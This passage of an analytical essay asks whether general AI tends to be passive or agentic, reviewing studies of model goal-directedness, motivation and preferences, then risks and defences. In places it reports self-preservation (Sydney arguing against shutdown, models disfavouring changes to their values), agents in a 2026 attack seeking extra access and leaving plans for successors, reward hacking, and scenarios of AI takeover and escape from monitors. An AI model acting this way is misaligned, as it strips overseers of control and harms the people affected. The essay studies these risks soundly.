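Auto-GPT shows that people wanted agents long before good ones existed. An independent developer released it about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, and it quickly became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, even though it often got stuck or repeated itself. The gap between chat assistants and useful agents therefore seems to reflect the models' limits more than a lack of demand. One of the 2012 commenters on Karnofsky's objection predicted much of this, reasoning that anyone with the technology for a general tool would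 also have it for a general agent, and that demand for agents would not fall.

The later products also fit the calculation about checking. Operator handed control back to the user for steps such as logging in or entering payment details, where a mistake could be expensive. Claude Code normally asked for permission before it changed files or ran most commands, but Anthropic included an option to skip these requests, with "dangerously" in its name as a warning. Some programmers evidently preferred speed to approving each action.

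How far agents have replaced assistants is harder to measure, because the answer depends heavily on whether one counts users or calls to the model. If 95 people each ask a chat assistant one question that takes one call, and five people each give an agent a task that takes 200 calls, agents account for 5% of the users and 91% of the calls. Agents would therefore look dominant in a company's report of computing use but rare in a survey of ordinary users. The number of people who choose an agent seems more informative about default motivation, since the number of calls would rise even if the same few people gave their agents longer tasks.

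### Who was right

In 2023 a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?*, asked how accurate the forecasts had been after 11 years. One participant thought both sides had been fairly wrong. Single systems had become useful for far more things than the tool camp expected, yet they were "extremely non-agentic", and the participant would have expected such general ability to require agency. Another disagreed, arguing that models predict people, who are agents. Some users of Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney, had found it trying to talk them out of shutting it down.

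A third participant thought AI was heading towards agents by default. The participant would admit to having been very wrong if three things were true of the leading systems in 2028, five years later: they were still basically autocomplete, they couldn't take long series of actions without people, and they couldn't learn as they went. This wouldn't count if the reason was that people had agreed to slow down. Agents could already take long series of actions by 2026, so the participant won't have to make that admission.

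Who was right in the 2012 dispute depends on which system counts as the first useful general AI. GPT-3 best supports those who expected passivity, since it only continued text. But it was arguably general without yet being useful, because developers had to write prompts carefully to get what they wanted from it, and few people would have given it work they would otherwise give to a skilled person.

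ChatGPT is a more natural choice for the first useful general AI, especially once it had GPT-4. People in many occupations used it for drafting, programming and advice, and they decided what to do with the results. By that standard, Karnofsky was right that it would be a tool, and Yudkowsky was too quick to doubt that tools were a natural default. However, Karnofsky expected a program that scored possible actions and displayed its reasoning. ChatGPT didn't have a separate scoring step that anyone could inspect, so it lacked the transparency that was supposed to make tools safe. Karnofsky was also right partly for the wrong reason, because developers started trying to turn these models into agents almost immediately.

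In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that he once thought the distinction between tools and agents was a strong candidate to explain why AI experts seemed unconcerned about risk, but that he changed his view as he got to know the field better.

Gwern's forecast has held up better over time. In 2022 the most generally capable systems were predictors that took no actions, which counted against the claim that tools would be less intelligent than agents. Within about two years of ChatGPT's release, the leading companies were selling agents and using reinforcement learning to improve their models' reasoning. If "useful" means able to finish a day's work without supervision, Gwern is clearly right that usefulness favors agents, but that definition almost requires an agent.

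All of these systems normally waited for a request, so they don't show whether usefulness also pushes builders away from strict passivity. OpenAI's Pulse, introduced in September 2025, comes closer to showing this. It does research overnight on topics it predicts will interest the user and presents the results in the morning, without a new prompt. The user has to switch it on and can switch it off, so in a way the standing goal is still hers. But she pays for Pulse partly so that she doesn't have to choose each night's work.

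## What tests show about motivation in current models

Pulse works overnight because its software calls the model without a new prompt, so the product's behavior is a poor guide to what the model would pursue. Researchers have tried to measure motivation more directly. Some test how hard a model works towards an assigned goal, and others look for goals that nobody gave it. A model can work hard on an assigned goal without having any goals of its own, like the travel assistant that goes to great lengths to get a ticket and has no interest in travel afterwards.

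### Telling low effort from low ability

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases by measuring a model's skill at the parts of a task and using that to work out how well it could do the whole task. The paper counts a model as fully goal-directed if it uses all the relevant ability it has, even if it has little.

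The tasks use virtual blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model has three to five blocks and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. For an 8 cm block, averaging 16 readings reduces the typical error from about 0.8 cm to about 0.2 cm. A model that is trying hard should therefore measure each block several times.

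The researchers also gave each model the smaller job of estimating one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it believes are tallest. The score compares the real tower with the simulated one:

goal-directedness = (actual height − random height) / (height predicted from skill − random height)

The random height, 15 cm, is the average height of a tower made from two blocks picked blindly. Suppose one model measures well enough that it should build a 17 cm tower, but it builds one of 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.6. A clumsier model that should reach only 16.2 cm, and does, scores 1. The towers are equally tall, but the first model scores lower because it had the skill to build a taller one.

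In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on this task and three others, such as dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Most models fell short of a full score, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built poorly matched towers.

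The models had already shown that they could measure better than this, and the researchers found that the larger task's longer text didn't explain the drop. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and those with higher scores mostly tried harder on a separate test in which a tower kept falling. So effort seems to be a fairly general trait of a model, and a change of wording can shift it only somewhat. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they stayed well below what its skill predicted.

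These results fit the description of a weakly motivated system, but another explanation is that developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be accepting less height to finish sooner. The score measures how fully a model serves the goal in the prompt, so it can't distinguish a model that doesn't try from one that is also serving another aim. It also relies on models making a full effort on the small tasks. If they don't, the predicted height is too low and the score is too high.

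The scores are also probably out of date. Developers now use reinforcement learning to make models persistent, which counteracts this kind of half-effort, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were persistent.

### What a useless key can show

A model with a full score might keep track of its goal, or it might only have habits that usually lead there. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for this difference in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model moved one square at a time through text mazes that it could see in full, and the researchers compared each move with the shortest route.

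The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. But it did about equally well when the researchers rotated a maze, mirrored it, or swapped the start and the goal. A model with a simple habit, such as usually moving right, would have done worse in some of these versions, so the result is reasonable evidence that the model was responding to where the goal was.

In another maze, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door before it could reach the goal, which it did every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. However, about 97% of its moves were correct, and some wrong moves would go towards the key by chance. In a third maze with two equally short routes, the model picked up a useless key from one of them in 67% of runs. It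 reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same maze without the key.

An agent that pursued the key only to open the door would ignore it once the door was gone. The model mostly ignored it, so its pursuit of the key was largely instrumental. The remaining attraction probably comes from the many games and puzzles in which a key matters, which makes it more like a habit than a plan.

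Arghal and colleagues also used probes, small programs trained to read particular information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, along with plans several moves long. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. After the model reasoned in writing, its internal activity contained less about the general layout and more about the next move.

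This helps explain some mistakes, since a model with a wrong map may choose a move that would be sensible if the map were right. It is weaker evidence of motivation, because a model that was only predicting another player's moves would need much the same map. The goal also came from the prompt. The probes are therefore some evidence of how a model pursues a goal it is given, but very little evidence of whether it has one of its own.

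### Consistent and random errors

When a model fails to do what people intended, the pattern of its failures may offer a clue about its goals. If it is pursuing the wrong goal, it should tend to go wrong in the same direction each time. If it is merely muddled, its errors should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by running a model many times on the same task and splitting its average squared error into two parts:

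error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual results and that average. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose three assistants each have to get a traveller to the airport 120 minutes before her flight, and each makes four trips:

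| Assistant | Minutes before the flight | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150, 150, 150, 150 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0% |
| B | 90, 150, 90, 150 | 0 | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| C | 120, 180, 120, 180 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 50% |

Assistant A behaves as if its target were 150 minutes. Assistant B is just as far off on every trip, but no single wrong target explains its results. Even A's perfect consistency doesn't prove that it has a different goal, since it could be using an old timetable.

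Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Some of this is because hard questions take longer. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, and their errors were much less consistent.

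As Qwen3 models got larger, their mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

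Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable AI will automatically pursue a goal single-mindedly.

However, a model can become less erratic even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If assistant C reduced its bias² from 900 to 100 and its variance from 900 to 300, its total error would fall from 1,800 to 400, while the share due to variance would rise from 50% to 75%. The finding is therefore compatible with METR's evidence that models can complete much longer tasks than before.

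Random errors are also easier to remove in some settings. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. That works for an exam, but an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as sending the wrong email.

The larger limitation is that these tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe training hadn't rewarded the wrong thing on them. They warn that where training has done so, consistent errors could become the main kind as models improve. The Hugging Face attack looks like an example, since hundreds of agents went wrong in the same way. The variation in a model's errors on science questions is a poor guide to how often flawed training will make many copies of it fail in the same way.

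### Asking a model how motivated it is

In all these tests, a person supplies the goal. It is harder to find out whether a model has goals that nobody supplied. One simple method is to ask it.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models tended to rate programming tasks highly and repetitive ones, such as counting from one to a billion, much lower. The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings. When the researchers asked the same question twice, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88.

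The models then did the tasks, and a language model graded the results. Higher motivation ratings went with better work, with average correlations between 0.33 and 0.41 depending on how the researchers asked about motivation. Squaring these correlations shows that only about 11% to 17% of the variation in quality goes along with the ratings. The ratings were even more weakly correlated with answer length.

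Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, though they say this implies nothing about inner experience. But the ratings could also follow from what the models have read. People often write that repetitive work is dull, so a model can give it a low rating without any reluctance of its own. Ability may also affect the ratings. No model can count to a billion in one reply, so that task would get both a low rating and a low grade even if the rating had no influence on the work. Nahum and colleagues found that the ratings combined two factors, which they call "want" and "able".

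A better check is to keep the task the same and change the motivation, which the researchers did by adding a sentence or two before each task. Models told that the task was meaningless or that their effort would make no difference gave lower ratings and wrote shorter, worse answers. Promising them $1,000 raised their ratings, but this kind of encouragement didn't reliably improve their work.

A high rating can thus rise further without any extra effort, which is a good reason not to treat a self-report as a drive. A model also has no obvious use for $1,000. The offer probably changed the ratings because the model plays a humanlike character, and people in the training text usually respond to money.

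### Choosing when someone asks

Choices may be more informative than ratings because they commit a model to doing something. Nahum and colleagues also offered models two tasks and told them to choose one and do it. The models tended to choose the task they had rated higher in a separate session, so the ratings do give some information about what a model will do. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

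In Anthropic's coin-flip experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to predict the side of the coin that led to the task it preferred, which suggests that such preferences can show up even when nobody asks about them. But in both experiments, the researchers wrote the options. A system could have strong preferences between tasks and still be completely passive, like the travel assistant with a favourite airline.

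Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave models somewhat more freedom. In each round of their game, the player chooses one of six potions to brew, picks ingredients in order, and finds out whether the recipe was right. Simple potions take two ingredients and hard ones take four, and some recipes contain clues to others. After 144 rounds of free choice, the player takes a surprise test on all the potions.

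The researchers compared 175 people with five models, each run 50 times. The people got no extra reward for learning recipes, yet they typically worked through the potions and then practised them in turn. On average they brewed the right potion in 40% of the learning rounds and 64% of the test rounds. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B, which tended to find a recipe that worked and keep using it, did better than people while learning but much worse on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did surprisingly badly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like a person and scored almost perfectly on the test, though its choices were less varied.

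Molinaro and colleagues describe the repeated use of a known recipe as a sign of reward hacking, because these models exploited the feedback without being told to maximise successes. That is plausible for models trained with reinforcement learning, but repeating the last successful answer is also an easy way to continue the text. Some choices had little to do with goals, since three of the five models favoured the first potion on the list more than people did.

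The result doesn't seem to depend on the magical theme or the text format. Most differences remained when the researchers replaced the potions with invented words. The conclusions also held for GPT-5.4, a newer model that played on the same kind of screen as the human players.

The experiment gives little support to the idea that these models have a general drive to explore. Most showed less of the curiosity that led people to learn recipes for no reward. But the game required models to make a choice in every round and gave them no option to stop. It therefore tested which goals models choose when they have to choose one, not whether they would set themselves a goal without being asked.

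### Agents left without a task

Ordinary chat models don't start work unasked, and Boudry takes their silence as a sign that they lack drives. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software doesn't run the model on a conversation between messages. A person under general anaesthetic doesn't pursue anything, but nobody would conclude that she has no ambitions. To find out what a model does when it is idle, someone has to keep running it without giving it a task.

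In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) did roughly this with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. His scaffold called each model ten times in a row and passed the final message from each call to the next as a private note. The model could store memories and write to a human operator, who mostly just answered, but it couldn't browse the web or run programs. Szeider ran each model three times, for 18 runs in total.

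None of the agents became idle. In seven runs, they set themselves projects. One agent running OpenAI's o3 began by reviewing what it knew about how ants find food. It then invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by working through the code without running it. In four other runs, the agents designed experiments on themselves. A Gemini agent, for example, incorrectly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. The remaining seven runs were mainly philosophical. One Claude Opus 4.1 agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to its own identity.

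This is weak evidence against passivity. Nobody had asked for an ant algorithm, but the instructions described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it must "proactively choose what to explore", so it was following instructions when it started a project. The scaffold also called the model again whatever it wrote, so it couldn't end the run. A fairer test of passivity would give an agent a small task, keep calling it after it had finished, and make clear that it was free to stop.

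The patterns were fairly consistent. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider calls these tendencies stable, but he set the randomness of the models' output very low, so three similar runs are weaker evidence of stability than they would otherwise be. He thinks the patterns probably reflect the training data, which seems right.

It is also doubtful that any of these agents had a lasting goal of its own. A model with such a goal should return to it when restarted without its notes. The o3 agent stayed with its algorithm for most of the run, but it had notes to remind it. Different GPT-5 runs led to different projects, such as designing artefacts in one and organising knowledge in another. Only a style of working carried over from one fresh start to the next.

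No agent asked for more abilities, complained about its limits or tried to keep running after the session. Omohundro's argument implies that capable agents with lasting goals would do these things, so their absence is mildly reassuring. The agents had few ways to get more abilities or keep running, though they could easily have asked the operator. The sample was also small. Even if agents asked for more abilities in one run in ten on average, there would be a 15% chance of seeing no requests in 18 runs.

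The agents in the Hugging Face attack did seek more access, and some left plans for their successors. This is consistent with the idea that a hard assignment makes such behaviour more likely than free time does. But the agents were also newer models with more training in persistence, which could also explain their behaviour.

### Whether preferences form a single ranking

If a model has values of its own, its choices should be consistent across many subjects. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety and two universities, tested this on 23 models. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then repeatedly showed each model two of these and asked which it would prefer.

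A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 92% of the time. When one set of these numbers predicts a model's choices well, its preferences are close to a single ranking with some noise.

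The fit improved as models got larger. One check is to look for circular preferences like those in the money pump. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. Larger models' preferences were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data.

This is strong evidence that the answers aren't random. Mazeika and colleagues go further and say that value systems have emerged in AI. But consistent preferences don't imply a goal, for the reasons that apply to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and a good actor playing one character could also answer consistently. The results show that a model can rank possible worlds when asked, but not that it does anything to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

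Another objection is that stated preferences depend on how someone asks. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, always chose the first option listed. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B favored the first option less, and GPT-4o hardly favored it at all. When the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro to play a student, they could predict its choices perfectly from the price, so that preference may well belong to the role rather than the model.

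To account for the order of options, Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. This sensibly treats a model that always picks the first option as indifferent, but partial order effects are harder to interpret. If a model picks *x* 95% of the time when *x* comes first and 35% when it comes second, the combined figure is 65%. That looks like a mild preference for *x*, although the model usually picks whichever option comes first.

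In the more recent *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found inconsistencies that remain when the wording and order stay fixed. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, and used a stricter test than counting circles. If a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, one ranking with independent noise would make it pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that picks A over C only 60% of the time breaks this rule, even though its preferences don't form a circle. All seven models broke the rule more often than such noise could explain.

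GPT-OSS-20B had to decide whom a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking fits all three choices. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings, each consistent in itself, and that different answers draw on different ones. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. This would fit the view of a model as a simulator of many characters.

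But even OLMo 3 7B's answers to factual questions about city populations were best described by nearly five rankings, although cities have only one correct order by size. Several rankings can therefore result from patchy knowledge as well as from competing values. The number also varied widely by subject. Gemma 4 31B's answers required only one ranking for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes.

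These findings conflict less with *Utility Engineering* than they first appear to. The models that Chawla and colleagues tested were fairly small, and a model can fail their stricter test while having few circular preferences. Large models' stated preferences seem consistent enough to be worth studying, but describing them with a single utility function probably overstates their consistency.

### Whether stated preferences guide action

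Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models use their preferences when answering open-ended questions. For instance, they asked which painting a model would save from a museum fire, without listing any options. The largest models named the painting with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. This is a useful check on the forced-choice results, but the models were still only answering hypothetical questions.

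The paper's most disturbing results need the same caution. It reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it values its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers didn't get these ratios by asking for them. They fitted a curve of the form

utility of *N* lives = *a* ln *N* + *b*

to the model's choices for each country, and worked out which numbers of lives had equal utility. The logarithm turns small gaps in utility into large ratios. If *a* is 0.5, a gap of 1.15 is enough to produce a ratio of ten to one. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it outright. That could mean that the choices reveal a hidden bias, or that the two kinds of question bring out different answers. Neither tells us what the model would do if it were allocating medicine.

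Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, especially when the change was large. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that an agent will protect its goals, but they say it doesn't show that present models resist such changes. Larger models also tended to give lower ratings to outcomes in which an AI gained power through force. If both preferences guided action, they could conflict when a developer tried to retrain a model that could prevent the retraining only by force.

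## What a passive general AI would and would not protect against

Passivity would hardly change some of the dangers people associate with general AI, but it would make others much less likely, especially the danger that a system will take power or resist correction for reasons of its own.

In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith's essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book lists four aspects of an AI's motives that affect whether it would "go rogue", for example by resisting shutdown or taking over. They are how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option, how averse it is to the steps involved, how much it wants to avoid the consequences of failing, and how much it wants the power it could gain. He calls the last one ambition. An unmotivated system has no ambition between tasks, so its developers don't have to rely on the other three to restrain it. It also has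 no lasting goals to protect, so it has no reason to stop anyone from retraining it.

A passive AI could still pursue ambitious goals if someone asked it to. Carlsmith expects companies to want AI that pursues distant outcomes on request. If a political party asks a passive system to win an election, money and influence are useful to the system until the votes are counted. A strictly passive system would stay within the request, but the party may not have said which methods it rules out. The system could also treat an attempt to cancel the task as an obstacle, like the chess program that can block its off switch. Passivity therefore protects well between tasks, but less well during a long one.

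### When the danger is in the request

Passivity gives almost no protection against a person who wants to do harm, because that person supplies the goal. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio observes that people consumed by hatred do limited damage today because they are fairly rare and generally lack the means to cause a catastrophe. A capable system that did whatever they asked could give them the means. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, had no goals; people chose the target and planned the attack.

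The danger also depends on how much of the work the system does. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that when a user has to guide an AI's actions or take them herself, her own expertise limits what she can achieve. An agent largely removes that limit. Suppose an attack has five difficult steps, and an untrained person has a 50% chance of getting each one right. She succeeds 3% of the time. If a chatbot's advice raises her chance on each step to 70%, she succeeds 17% of the time. If an agent does each step with 90% reliability, the attack succeeds 59% of the time. A completely passive agent, which waits for a request and stops when the task is done, could still do all five steps. A system that only gives advice is safer here because people still have to carry out the steps themselves.

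Weak motivation might protect against misuse more than passivity would. A system that cut corners and flattered its users might tell a would-be poisoner that his harmless mixture was deadly. This would be a poor safeguard, though, because the same system would give bad advice to doctors, and developers are training models to be more persistent.

A user can also cause harm by accident. In one of Bengio's examples, someone asks an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because the instructions weren't clear about what counts as harm and people are the main obstacle. An AI able to do this would probably know that nobody wanted that outcome. But a passive system may not be trying to do what the user meant, in which case knowing this wouldn't prevent the harm.

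Less dramatic cases seem much more likely. For example, a hospital might ask for fewer patients waiting over a year, and the system might remove from the waiting list everyone who fails to answer one message. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that the actions an agent will choose to achieve an assigned goal are difficult to predict.

Passivity is more useful after such a mistake. The hospital can tell the system to put the patients back, and the system has no reason to defend its earlier work. This works for errors that people notice in time and can reverse. But waiting for permission to start doesn't slow an agent down once it has started. If it sends one email a second and someone takes ten minutes to notice the problem, it will have sent 600.

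Someone can also use a scaffold to turn a passive model into an agent, as Bengio noted of Auto-GPT. A participant in *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a LessWrong discussion, accepts that a bit of scaffolding may be enough for some systems, but argues that being able to choose not to add it is "an importantly different situation". That is true for whoever controls the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can watch for dangerous uses and cut off the people responsible. But once anyone can download the weights, thousands of people have the choice, and some of them will want an agent.

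### Harm from systems that please people

Drexler thinks the main danger comes from selecting AI for how well it pleases people. In *The Resource Frame*, he argues that this could have catastrophic effects, which he describes as "risks to human agency, capability, judgment, and values".

Suppose a company tests two versions of an assistant that comments on business plans. One version tells a customer that her café will probably lose money, while the other praises her vision. If customers prefer the second version 55% of the time, the company will see a clear difference over thousands of conversations and may well release that version. Both versions are passive, since they answer the question and stop, but the customer with the flattering assistant is more likely to lose her savings.

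Something like this happened in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The quick withdrawal is somewhat reassuring because it shows that people can notice flattery and object to it. They may be worse at noticing subtler problems. In a METR study the same year, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them about 20% slower. Those tools are now out of date, so the study is weak evidence about whether AI slows programmers today, but it shows that skilled people can be badly wrong about whether an AI is helping them.

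Drexler suggests that this kind of harm may be more insidious than harm from a rogue AI, because the systems succeed at what people selected them to do. He gives less reason to think it would be catastrophic. His main precedent is social media, but people can still criticise social media companies, regulate them and delete their own accounts.

The worry is more serious for passive AI than this comparison suggests, because passive AI leaves the important decisions to people. A minister who has spent ten years with an adviser that agrees with her can still reject its plans, but she may have lost the habit of looking for mistakes in them. Passivity is a much weaker safeguard if the people giving the orders have poor judgement. It does offer some protection against addictive use, since a strictly passive assistant won't send messages to win back a user who has stopped talking to it.

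### When one system is enough

Even if most general systems are passive, a few might not be. The LessWrong commenter who called 999 harmless systems "relatively uninteresting" was relying on an argument about numbers. If each of *n* systems independently has a probability *p* of turning out to be dangerously goal-directed, then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of 1,000 systems has an independent 0.1% chance of not being passive, the probability that at least one is not passive is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 10,000 systems it is over 99.99%. To keep the probability below 1% with 1,000 systems, each system's chance would have to be no more than about one in 100,000. So a default that holds 99.9% of the time may not be good enough.

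However, the chances are unlikely to be independent. Many products use the same few underlying models, and as Drexler notes, developers quickly adopt one another's methods. Suppose each underlying model has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and every system built on it shares its tendencies:

| 1,000 systems built on | Chance of at least one dangerous system | Average number of dangerous systems if there are any |
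|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate models | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10 models, 100 systems each | 1% | 100 |
| 1 model | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The expected number of dangerous systems is the same in every row, at one. Correlation makes dangerous systems less likely to appear at all, but much more numerous when they do, and a hundred similar systems may be able to cooperate. The Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents went wrong together, looks more like the lower rows than the top one.

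Our own uncertainty has a similar effect. If there is a 50% chance that current methods never produce a dangerous system and a 50% chance that they do so 0.2% of the time, the average chance for each system is still 0.1%. But the probability of at least one dangerous system among 1,000 falls from 63% to 43%.

These calculations cover only systems that become dangerous by accident. Bengio's simplest scenario is that someone builds one on purpose. If people discover a way to build a rogue AI and it becomes generally accessible, he says, it would take only "one or a few genocidal humans" to use it. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require huge amounts of money and expertise. He adds that even if we knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it isn't clear how to prevent others from building the dangerous kind. This seems a better reason for concern than the 63% figure, because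 we can infer little about what a determined person could make from what AI is like by default. But his scenario depends on the method and the hardware being widely available, which governments and companies can influence.

The best reply to both versions is that a dangerous system would exist alongside 999 passive ones, which matter if they are at least as capable and people use them for defence. Suppose defenders can stop 95% of dangerous systems before they cause a catastrophe. With 1,000 independent systems, the probability of at least one catastrophe then falls from 63% to about 5%. Relatedly, Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an AI would be so dominant that it could take over very easily, and he sees no reason to assume this for AI of intermediate ability.

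Passive systems could be good at some kinds of defence. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, Bengio proposed using AI without goals to monitor untrusted agents and reject potentially dangerous inputs or outputs. People would have to set this up, because a passive system won't look for intruders unasked, and they would have to be willing to act on its warnings.

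Defence would help much more against an attempt to take over than against an attempt to destroy. A system trying to gain power slowly would have to get past the defenders repeatedly, and they could learn from each attempt, whereas a system that released a dangerous virus might need to succeed only once.

### Using a passive period for safety research

If passive systems come first, people might be able to use them to prepare for more dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) made a version of this argument. OpenAI planned to train AI to help with research on making AI do what people intend, and thought language models were well suited to this partly because they aren't independent agents to begin with. OpenAI also acknowledged that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous to use.

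Carlsmith is more hopeful and calls the idea "AI for AI safety". He thinks it could work if very useful AI systems "safely follow instructions about as reliably as current models do". It would help especially if developers got better at preventing models from exploiting flaws in their rewards, since a model that does this may only appear to be doing good research. He doesn't require the systems to be passive, but he thinks that AI with fairly short-term motives could be useful for safety research and for spotting suspicious behaviour. (When he wrote this, he was about to start a job at Anthropic, though he was speaking only for himself.)

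The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 came from a leading company and didn't follow instructions safely. This is a reason not to assume that models will stay reliable as they improve. Carlsmith's plan could still work, because a team can give a model research tasks with clear limits and check the results, which is easier than supervising tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises.

The plan also depends on what else people do with the systems. Suppose dangerous agents are six years away at the normal pace of research, and passive AI makes all research three times faster. The agents then arrive in two years, and safety researchers have done six years' worth of work by then, the same amount they would have done without AI. Safety researchers gain only if AI speeds up their work more than it speeds up the development of agents, or if developers deliberately slow down.

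Another objection is that what researchers learn from passive systems may not apply to later agents. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes insights from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs tend to become more driven, and more like agents, as developers train them to be more effective. If so, later systems will lack the passivity that made the earlier ones safe.

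Suppose researchers give a passive model 10,000 chances to copy itself to another computer, and it never does. They can then be 95% confident that it would do so in less than about 0.03% of similar tests. But that figure doesn't apply to a successor with different training, which may also have better opportunities to escape. Carlsmith acknowledges that safe motives would have to carry over to new situations the first time failure would be disastrous.

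The objection is much weaker against research that produces tools. If a passive model finds a security hole and engineers repair it, the repair will also keep out an agent. A method for detecting hidden goals might also work on agents, though researchers would need to test it on networks in which they had deliberately planted such goals. Passive systems therefore seem more valuable as research assistants than as evidence that their successors will be safe.

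### Why indifference is not benevolence

People sometimes describe both dangerous AI and passive AI as indifferent, but in different senses. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a LessWrong post, argues that an AI that was truly indifferent to people would destroy them. That conclusion makes sense for an AI that wants something else and has a use for the land, energy or materials that people need to live. An unmotivated system is indifferent to everything, including people, so it has no reason to take these things.

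A passive AI would have no reason to object if somebody wanted to seize power. People who seize power illegally have usually needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If a passive AI could do their jobs, a would-be dictator would have fewer people to persuade. An AI with good values might refuse to help him.

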